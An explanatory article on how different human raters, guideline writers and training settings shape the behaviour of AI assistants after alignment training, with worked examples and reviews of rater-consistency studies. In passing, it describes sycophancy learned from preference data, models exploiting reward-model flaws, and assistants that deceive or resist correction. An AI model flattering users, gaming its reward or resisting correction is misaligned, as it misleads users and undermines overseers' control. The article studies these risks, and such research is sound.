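# How different human trainers and oversight providers change the outcome of AI alignment training

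## What do human trainers and oversight providers do to an AI system?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then give the model alignment training, which uses example answers and judgments to steer it towards replies the company considers useful and safe. A trainer is a person who supplies example answers or judgments for this training. Oversight provider is a broader term for any person, organisation or AI model that supplies judgments during training or writes the rules for making them.

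If two people train copies of the same model with the same method and questions, do they end up with the same assistant? Suppose one trainer, Dora, lost her savings when her café failed, and another, Felix, left a salaried job at thirty and would do it again. A user with a steady job and eight months of savings asks whether to quit and open a bakery. Dora prefers answers that start by discussing the savings, while Felix prefers ones that start with the bakery.

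### From text predictor to assistant

Before alignment training, the model is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given rather than really answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through alignment training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Given the bakery question, a base model might continue with a second forum post or a series of strangers' comments. Neither Dora nor Felix has influenced the model yet, but many people with opinions about quitting jobs have, because it learned from text they wrote.

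Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. A person called the demonstrator writes good answers to many prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The demonstrator has more freedom than anyone later in the process. Dora, for example, can put the rent in her opening sentence, leave out the encouragement and decide that four sentences are enough. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Where that has happened, the answers reflect the stronger model's taste, which in turn reflects the taste of whoever trained that model.

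Writing ideal answers is slow, and for tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that training moves on to comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write a perfect one. The trainer who compares them, called a rater, sees two replies to one prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the replies and the choice together make a preference pair. On the bakery question, one reply might warn that eight months of savings is thin and ask about the rent, while the other might congratulate the user and sketch a plan for the first year. Dora picks the first reply and Felix picks the second.

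Raters can only choose between the replies they see, so if neither reply asks whether the user has children to support, Dora cannot reward that question. Developers like to collect comparisons on replies from the current version of the model, because each model has its own writing habits and judgments are most useful on those habits. The strength of a rater's preference can also be lost. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters mark it on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to better or worse for training. A slight preference of Dora's would then count the same as a strong preference of Felix's.

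Developers use the pairs for preference optimisation, which means training a model to give the replies that raters prefer. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies as the raters would. The assistant then produces replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model has to score replies Dora never saw, about mortgages and divorces as well as bakeries, and it may have learned her concern for savings or only her liking for replies that contain a question. Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.

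The engineers who run this stage also decide how much the raters' preferences affect the model. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state, since a model optimized too freely for the score can exploit flaws in the reward model. Dora's and Felix's preferences change the model little under a strong penalty, while a weak one lets through more of their preferences and more of the reward model's mistakes.

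In a newer kind of reinforcement learning, a program scores each reply instead of a human rater. It checks whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code runs, and the result is the reward. The bakery question has no answer key, so a trainer's taste can influence the reward far more there than in arithmetic.

### Who decides what

Dora would probably never deal with the developer directly. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process and describes how companies buy it. The developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on long written instructions full of corner cases, and the vendor organises the people. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of the early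 judgments than of later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company hires crowd workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

Somebody other than the rater makes a choice at each of these steps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts the choices into selecting the raters, wording their instructions, checking their work and combining their answers. Wording alone can change the task, because a rater has to guess at the company's view when asked "Which best fits company policy?" and at the public's when asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"

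Testing human trainers can narrow their range considerably before any AI training starts. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-like model replies are across 47 languages, describes this unusually clearly. The researchers marked the test answers themselves, set a pass mark of 80% and retrained any rater who fell below it. Raters from an outside vendor first had to pass the vendor's own quizzes. The test covered tone, among other categories, so a rater who judged tone differently from the researchers would have had to learn their standard, although an 80% pass mark still allows disagreement on one test item in five.

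Other people, above the raters, write down what the assistant should be like. Anthropic has published such a text for Claude, and Amanda Askell wrote most of it. It covers cases like the bakery question. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that when someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision belongs to that person. They also warn against empty validation, wishy-washy answers and unrequested lectures. This guidance rules out Felix at his most gushing and Dora at her most forbidding. It does not settle whether the concern comes in the first sentence or the last, or how much of it there should be, so a rater's preference can still affect both.

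OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision organised the text around five values and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Presumably that leaves more of the style to whoever compares the replies, unless OpenAI settles it another way. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any such document governs the finished model. Lambert points out that developers may put very different amounts of effort into making a model follow its specification, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the Spec affects data collection.

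Some developers also use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a human rater. Much of Dora's influence then passes to whoever picks the judge and writes its instructions.

The last trainer may be the user, such as the person with the bakery plan. Many products let users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two replies and asked which they prefer. Some products use this feedback to train the model, while others use it only to measure the model. When the feedback is used for training, the user becomes a rater who hasn't passed a quiz or read any guidelines, and who has a personal stake in the answer. The user also gives this feedback long before learning how the bakery did.

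### Values, taste, skill and care

Dora and Felix can choose differently for several reasons, and the record of a preference pair looks the same whichever it was.

Raters may hold different values. Dora thinks an adviser should above all protect people from ruin, while Felix gives more weight to their freedom to take a chance. Raters may also have different tastes. Even if two of them want the same advice, one might like it warm and the other blunt, or one might dislike bullet points. They also differ in skill. A rater who knows small businesses will notice that an optimistic first-year plan has left out tax, while one who doesn't will find the plan convincing. Care varies too, even within one person. At the end of a long shift, Felix may pick the longer reply because it looks like more work went into it.

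Liu and colleagues give an example in which skill, taste and values are hard to tell apart. It comes from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on several models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The participant preferred the Ramaphosa reply. That could reflect knowledge of the right name (skill), a liking for fuller answers (taste) or a belief that an assistant ought to admit its limits (value). A reward model trained on this pair gets no information about which reason applied.

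The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Collecting more judgments tends to cancel out random slips, but not a steady habit such as always choosing the longer reply, even though that habit also comes from carelessness. Developers can address gaps in skill by training raters or hiring experts. A difference in values is not a mistake, however much data or training developers add, and whether to remove it at all depends on what the raters are there for.

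Coyne separates three views of the rater's role. Raters may be an extension of the designers, in which case Dora's job is to choose as the company would, and her own view of risk is an error whenever it leads her to choose differently. They may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, in which case Dora's view of risk is exactly what the company asked for. Coyne places tests against answers that the designers marked in advance under the extension view. Such a test does not distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with different values, so a developer who wanted a representative public would be screening part of it out. Lambert considers it still an open question whether paid raters set their own values aside when the instructions ask them to.

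### The trainer effect

The trainer effect is the difference in a trained model's behaviour caused by who supplied the feedback, with everything else held equal. Everything else includes the base model, the prompts, the available replies, the number of judgments, the guidelines, and the training method and its settings. It also includes the instructions the model receives during testing. For example, a business that builds a careers service on an assistant can tell it to be cautious, and that caution would not come from Dora.

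An estimate of a trainer's effect must also exclude differences due to chance. Training involves random steps, so two runs on Dora's judgments alone would produce slightly different models, which is called run-to-run variation. If Dora's model differs from Felix's no more than it differs from a second model trained on Dora's judgments, the comparison does not show a trainer effect.

Holding the replies equal is difficult because developers often collect preferences in rounds (Meta did so in 14 stages for its Llama 2 model), and each round uses replies from the latest version. After one round, Dora's copy and Felix's copy write somewhat differently, so Dora and Felix no longer judge the same replies. An experimenter can keep the replies fixed to measure the effect of the judgments alone, or let them diverge, which is closer to real practice, where a small early difference might grow or disappear.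 The two designs could give quite different results for the same two people.

Trainers who disagree may still produce similar models. If Dora and Felix clashed over the bakery but agreed on nearly everything else, most of what their models learned would be the same. Developers also usually practise pooled training, in which they train one model on many raters' feedback as if it came from one person. Dora's caution and Felix's boldness may then largely offset each other, and replacing either of them might change very little. Two models can also differ when their trainers agree on everything, because of run-to-run variation.

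A difference between models may also have no bearing on safety, as when one assistant uses headings and the other doesn't. It is more serious if one of them deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or resists correction. Flattery falls in between. Suppose Felix rewards enthusiasm so consistently that his assistant praises a user who has plainly misread the bakery's accounts. Lambert lists this tendency to agree too much, called sycophancy, among the biases that a model can pick up from preference data, and traces it to human weaknesses that labelling criteria often leave out.

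Taste and safety may also be harder to separate than these examples suggest. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that is not in the person's interest. Such a model might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This is Anthropic's stated understanding of its own models, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If it is right, Dora's preference for replies that refer people to an accountant could change how her assistant treats someone who writes about a death in the family.

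## How much do trainers disagree, and how much of the disagreement is stable preference?

A model can learn Dora's caution only if she shows it repeatedly. If she preferred the cautious bakery reply on Monday and the encouraging one on Thursday, her choices would cancel out. A trainer effect therefore requires lasting differences between trainers, which one day's disagreement between Dora and Felix can't establish.

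### Four parts of a rating

Suppose Dora and Felix score both bakery replies from 0 to 100, then score them again a week later. The numbers are invented.

| | Cautious reply, week 1 | Cautious reply, week 2 | Encouraging reply, week 1 | Encouraging reply, week 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 74 | 66 | 28 | 32 | 50 |
| Felix | 63 | 57 | 84 | 76 | 70 |

All eight scores average 60. Each score depends partly on the reply. The cautious reply averages 65, 5 above the overall average, and the encouraging one averages 55. Each score also depends on the rater's general leniency. Dora averages 10 points below the overall average and Felix 10 above. If only these two effects mattered, Dora would give the cautious reply 60 + 5 − 10 = 55. She gives it 70 on average, and the extra 15 points are her particular reaction to that reply. In week 1 she gave it 74, and the last 4 points are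 momentary noise. Her score of 74 is therefore 60 + 5 − 10 + 15 + 4.

Squaring each part and averaging over the eight scores gives its share of the total spread. In this example, particular reactions account for 62% of the spread, leniency for 28%, the replies themselves for 7% and momentary noise for 3%.

If Dora chooses between the replies instead of scoring them, her leniency doesn't affect the result, because she is equally strict with both. She prefers the cautious reply by 40 points. Of those, 10 come from the replies and 30 from her particular reactions to them. Felix prefers the encouraging reply by 20 points. Leniency does matter when raters score replies one at a time, as they do in many safety datasets.

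Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) formalized this split in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found evidence for all four parts in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a similar split for professional judgment, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies it to cancer treatment. One oncologist may consistently mark out larger areas for radiation than another (leniency, roughly), and may also respond differently to particular kinds of tumour. Kahneman and his co-authors call both noise because two doctors looking at the same scan ought to agree, but it is much less clear that two people giving career advice ought to agree.

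To separate a person's particular reaction to a reply from momentary noise, you have to ask them about the same reply more than once. The most widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeat ratings, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. If Dora had scored the cautious reply only once, nobody could tell how close to 74 she would score it the following week.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

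A few studies have asked the same people to judge the same replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged pairs of replies, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where their first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%). The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for testing models.

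Raters who agree on two-thirds of pairs may still have the same preferences. Suppose raters can't call two replies equal, and each judgment has a 20% chance of departing from the rater's settled preference. One rater judging the same pair twice will then give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and so will two raters with identical settled preferences. Only agreement below that level would point to a lasting difference between raters.

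*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite pattern when people rated how similar two model replies were. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.373 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but individual raters gave highly stable scores when the same pair came back after a long delay with the replies in reverse order. However, people may be more consistent when judging similarity than when judging which reply is better.

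Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a much larger test on moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026). Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and patients shuffled.

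People departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with a little over a third of the time for someone tossing a coin. Answers changed most when some facts favored one choice and some favored another. They also changed somewhat more when people took longer to decide. Both patterns suggest that much of the instability came from difficult choices rather than careless clicking.

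Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. Some participants changed individual answers while their weights stayed fairly steady. Others gradually relied more on the fact they cared about most. That shift could come from tiredness or from working out what they think.

Instability made people harder to model. When the researchers trained a small model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with unstable answers and weights than for the group stable in both. The gap shrank to 5 points for a model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors for every group. The models predicted only kidney choices, so these figures may not carry over to assistants. The participants were also selected for attention and persistence, because the researchers excluded people from the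 original 1,410 who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions. Two weeks is also a short time over which to measure stability. A later project, PRISM-X, looked at the stability of stated preferences over two years.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to constructed preferences to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give only because someone asked. Constructed preferences are opinions a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and they might be different tomorrow. Genuine preferences hold up over time and under different wording. The researchers treat failures of the task itself, such as a rater misreading the screen, as a separate problem.

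The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in AI feedback by searching PRISM for raters who had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on how the researchers read each case.

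Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. It includes a few pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. For these, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The second wording asked about maximising power output, and raters on average scored it 15 points lower, so some of them may have seen a real difference in danger.

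In their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each rater scored prompts on one theme, such as privacy or child harm. They compared the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random batches of the same rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the rater was no steadier within a theme than across random prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their judgments had some structure. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.19 points on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive, so it would not average out.

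Part of the gap may also arise because the measure compares ratings of different prompts within a theme, not repeated ratings of one prompt. A strict rater who gives nearly every privacy prompt 90 would count as consistent, while a rater who rates mild questions differently from serious ones might count as inconsistent. The second rater would be more permissive on average but no less sure of their opinions.

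The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix puts the number at 17 of 150, or 11.3%. Another 11 verdicts changed when only the less consistent raters voted. The reported 18.6% probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Even by the smaller count, the choice of raters changed the verdict on about one prompt in nine. No one trained a model on the filtered ratings, so the effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

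Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict raters' inconsistency from age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits, and found almost nothing that would help a developer screen out inconsistent raters in advance. They estimate that roughly half of the remaining variation was between themes and only about 11% between raters, so changing the questions might reduce inconsistency more than changing the raters. Traits can still predict which way someone leans. *PluriHarms* reports that education and past experience of toxic behaviour, combined with the content of the prompt, help explain disagreements about harm.

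### When working conditions change the rater

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that momentary noise may not always cancel out in a large dataset. A rater who reads about abuse and self-harm for weeks under time pressure might begin to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could all shift in the same direction.

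In their hypothetical example, a fifth of all judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating reply. This raises the overall rate by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove that increase, and it may not add much information either. If raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, 1,000 raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones.

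Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers to illustrate their proposed mechanism and did not measure them. Other researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. It is still a hypothesis that raters who compare chatbot replies are under similar strain and that it changes their choices. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but this requires work records that companies keep private. The paper's proposed pilot study would test only whether its measures of supportive language work on model replies.

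If the hypothesis is right, Dora could have a preference that lasts through her six-week contract and then ends. It would look stable in any test repeated during the contract, and a developer could mistake it for one of her values.

### The person or the group

At least some disagreement between raters is not random, because knowing who gave a rating helps predict it. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 2,614 people's ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a text that was new to the model. Some versions received the person's age, gender, race and education, while others received only an arbitrary ID number. Demographics improved the predictions a little, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID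 number made no substantial difference. They ran each version 30 times, so run-to-run variation is an unlikely explanation for these results.

Even the small benefit from demographics came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them as an ID number would. There was no consistent benefit for raters with common profiles. Neither demographics nor ID numbers appreciably helped the model predict raters it had never encountered. All the raters were in the United States. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a contrary study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers did not.

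The ID number's advantage could also come largely from leniency. A person who calls almost nothing offensive is easy to predict, but that leniency would not show if the same person compared two replies. The result is good evidence that individuals have lasting habits, but somewhat weaker evidence that they would produce different preference pairs.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used eight datasets of safety ratings to measure how much of the variation in raters' leniency is explained by the groups they belong to. On average, demographics accounted for 5.25% of the variation between raters, and cultural region for 5.08%. Most of the variation was between people in the same group. Still, about 10% of the items would pass as safe if developers ignored culture, even though raters from some cultural background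 considered them unsafe.

This is why group averages may understate how much individuals differ. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 10 points, and group membership explains 5% of its variance. Two groups of equal size would differ by about 4.5 points on average, while two random people from the same group would typically differ by about 11. Averages can also hide reactions entirely. If half of all former café owners reacted like Dora and half like Felix, the group would seem to have no strong view about the bakery. The same caution applies to any comparison of groups, including Ali and colleagues' work with raters in the United States and Germany. However, differences between individuals are only useful to know about if they last, and a single rating per person exaggerates them by adding momentary noise.

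### Is disagreement only noise, or only a difference in values?

Some training methods treat all disagreement as error. In *RE-PO* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues assume that every pair of replies has one true preference, which raters report with varying reliability. Their method estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives less weight to choices that seem wrong. They cite earlier analyses suggesting that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. Their method raised models' win rates on a common benchmark by up to 7 percentage points.

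However, in a pool of nine Doras and one Felix, the method would probably rate Felix as unreliable. If it estimated that one of his choices was more likely wrong than right, training would push the model towards the reply he rejected. The method could therefore treat a consistent minority preference the same way as a habit of clicking the wrong button. The benchmark gains show that the reweighting is useful, but not that the choices it discounted were mistakes. Noise alone also doesn't account for the people who disagreed with each other about similarity but answered consistently themselves, or for the kidney participants, whose answers were far more consistent than chance.

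*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a formal model of the opposite view, in which every label is a valid, noise-free judgment and differences between labels reflect differences between people. This model seems a poor fit when one person scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, because it is hard to see what value would lead them to do so.

Stable disagreement doesn't have to come from values either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both could answer consistently for years, and a clearer question would resolve the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) identifies forced choice as another source of disagreement. If Dora and Felix think both bakery replies are fine but have to pick one, they may pick differently, and the data will record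 a disagreement even though they share the same opinion.

How much of the disagreement is stable preference depends on what raters are judging. The share is probably close to zero for replies to "Hello" and much higher for decisions about who gets a kidney. Advice about quitting a job seems closer to the kidney case, since people often already have strong views about it.

### One rater or three

Developers could try to remove individual quirks by having several people judge each pair of replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tested whether this improves training. Three people judged which reply in each pair was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs where all three raters agreed, every judgment including the conflicting ones, and one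 randomly chosen judgment per pair.

The versions worked about equally well. On test pairs where all three raters agreed, a reward model with no training on this data predicted the choice 66.8% of the time, and the trained models did so between 70.6% and 71.0% of the time. When the test used one randomly chosen rater's judgment for each pair, the untrained model scored 59.0% and the trained ones between 58.9% and 60.2%, which is almost no improvement. Single judgments were therefore good enough for training but too noisy for testing whether the training had worked. Results were similar for a second type of reward model, which compared the replies side by side.

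This supports the common practice of collecting one judgment per pair when the aim is to learn what raters have in common. Individual reactions presumably cancelled out across the dataset. But the judgments came from a mixture of people. If Dora had judged every pair, her reactions would have been consistent and would not have cancelled out. The test also used only pairs on which raters were unanimous, which left out the cases where individual taste mattered most.

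## How does a trainer's preference turn into a model's behaviour?

Preference optimisation turns raters' choices into model behaviour in two steps, each with a standard formula. Together, the formulas predict how much a difference between Dora and Felix will grow or shrink in the model's behaviour.

### From choices to rewards

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a reward, a number for how good the rater finds it, and that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

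chance of preferring reply 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Rewards can't be observed directly, so training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If Felix picks a direct answer over a hedged one 70% of the time across many comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If he picked it 95% of the time, the difference would be about 2.9. This method therefore measures the strength of a preference by how consistently the trainer chooses, so inconsistent choices count as a weak preference.

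### From rewards to replies

The second step balances a high average reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the fine-tuned one. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new reply probabilities have moved from the old ones. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

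For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and r(y) is the reply's reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. A smaller β moves the model further from where it started, towards replies with higher reward, because dividing rewards by a smaller number magnifies the differences between them.

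With only two possible replies, the formula can be written in terms of the odds of choosing one over the other. If the reward model has learned a rater's choices exactly, training multiplies the model's starting odds by the rater's odds raised to the power 1/β.

DPO solves the same formula for the reward, which gives β times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two replies' rewards, so DPO can learn from raters' comparisons without a reward model. In theory both methods lead to the same trained model, but with limited data they can produce different ones.

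### Dora and Felix each train a model

Suppose the starting model gives direct and hedged answers equally often. Felix prefers the direct answer 70% of the time and Dora 40%. At β = 0.5, Felix's odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so his model answers directly 84% of the time. The table gives the share of direct answers from models trained on Felix's judgments, on Dora's, and on equal numbers from both.

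| Judgments used | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix's | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| Dora's | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| Both equally | 55% | 60% | 88% |

At β = 1, the models match their trainers' frequencies, so they differ by 30 percentage points, as Felix and Dora do. At β = 0.1, they differ by 98 points. An engineer can therefore more than triple the trainer effect by changing β alone.

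The last row shows the result when the developer pools the judgments. Dora supplied half of them and prefers the hedged answer 60% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the pooled model gives that answer only 12% of the time, because the pooled judgments slightly favour the other answer.

Individual raters matter much less in a large pool. With 50 Felixes and 50 Doras, replacing one Dora with another Felix raises the share of direct answers at β = 0.1 from 88.1% to 89.4%. The ratio of Felixes to Doras still matters a lot. With two Doras for every Felix, the pooled preference is exactly 50%, and the model answers directly half the time at any β. With three Doras for every Felix, the share at β = 0.1 falls to 27%.

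The example simplifies real training, where an assistant chooses among countless replies, its reward model learns from limited data, and developers often stop before the model reaches the ideal solution. A real starting model also has leanings of its own, and so do reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting differences between reward models built on different base models, even when they were trained on identical preference data.

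The example also assumes that Felix's 70% applies to every question. He might instead always want a direct answer about opening hours and never want one about chest pain. The reward model receives the question as input, so it could learn both preferences, and a small β would then strengthen each without erasing either. Or Felix might always want direct answers and have made his other choices by mistake, in which case a model that answers directly 99.98% of the time is closer to what he wants than one that matches his 70%. Harder optimisation does damage when the minority choices reflect a real preference that the model can't link to a particular kind of question.

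### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the trained model almost completely ignores a minority preference. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51% to 49% split would be enough, because the majority's reply has a slightly higher reward and a model that only maximises reward will always give it. With a neutral starting model and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the paper calculates that any preference above 70% becomes more than 99%. This happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

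Their main explanation, however, is that the starting model's probabilities are lopsided. The formula multiplies by π₀(y), so a reply that the starting model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies per prompt from Meta's Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that reply length is partly responsible, since each extra word makes a reply less probable.

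*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The example of Dora and Felix supports this view, since Dora's preference nearly vanished even though their starting model was neutral. A lopsided starting model can still worsen the problem, or offset it if it leans towards the minority.

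β may also matter less in practice than these calculations suggest. A learned reward model can get the size of reward differences wrong, and Xiao and colleagues point out that β then partly serves to correct the scale.

Their proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model gives replies in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. The plain version damaged the models' language, and one sample reply just repeated the word "thank". A modified version, which keeps the old penalty for replies that are improbable under the starting model, cut the mismatch between the assistant's and the reward model's preferences by about 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on a smaller model. Matching assumes that the raters' proportions are worth reproducing. That seems reasonable for the tone of career advice, but if 30% of raters picked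 a wrong date, a perfectly matched model would give that date 30% of the time.

### Strict and lenient raters

A rater's general leniency cancels out here too, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, r₁ − r₂. But a rater who is lenient only towards long replies has a preference for length, which changes that difference when one reply is long and the other is short.

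A trainer's leniency can matter a great deal when developers collect absolute scores and use a pass mark to sort them into good and bad. Suppose Dora and Felix agree that reply X is 10 points better than reply Y, but Dora scores them 55 and 45 while Felix scores them 75 and 65. If the pass mark is 60, both replies are bad by Dora's scores and good by Felix's. A model trained to imitate good replies would learn from both if Felix scored them and from neither if Dora did. If the labels instead marked which requests are safe to answer, a model trained on Dora's labels would refuse more.

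Mixing their scores can even reverse the order of two replies. If Dora scores X and Felix scores Y, X fails with 55 and Y passes with 65, although both think X is better. The developer could subtract each rater's average score before applying the pass mark, provided the records show who gave each score and the raters saw comparable replies.

### What pooling computes

A reward model trained on pooled data doesn't receive the rater's name. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input. They proved that if data is unlimited and every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

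Suppose five people rank three replies to the bakery question. Three people put the encouraging reply first, the cautious one second and a bare referral to an accountant last. The other two put the cautious reply first, the referral second and the encouraging reply last.

| Reply | Against encouraging | Against cautious | Against referral | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | – | wins 3 of 5 | wins 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
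| Cautious | wins 2 of 5 | – | wins 5 of 5 | 0.7 |
| Referral | wins 2 of 5 | wins 0 of 5 | – | 0.2 |

The cautious reply gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the encouraging one. If the developer had left out the referral, which nobody ranked first, the encouraging reply would have got the highest reward. Whoever chooses which replies the raters rank can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

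The Borda count can also rank replies differently from average welfare, meaning how satisfied people are on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while the low-income users badly need to hear about it. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 students value a reply at 0.6 without the grant and 0.5 with it, and the other 20 value it at 0 without and 1 with. Mentioning the grant gives the higher average, 0.60 against 0.48, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the pooled reward model ranks it lower. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β = 0.1, the trained chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million replies.

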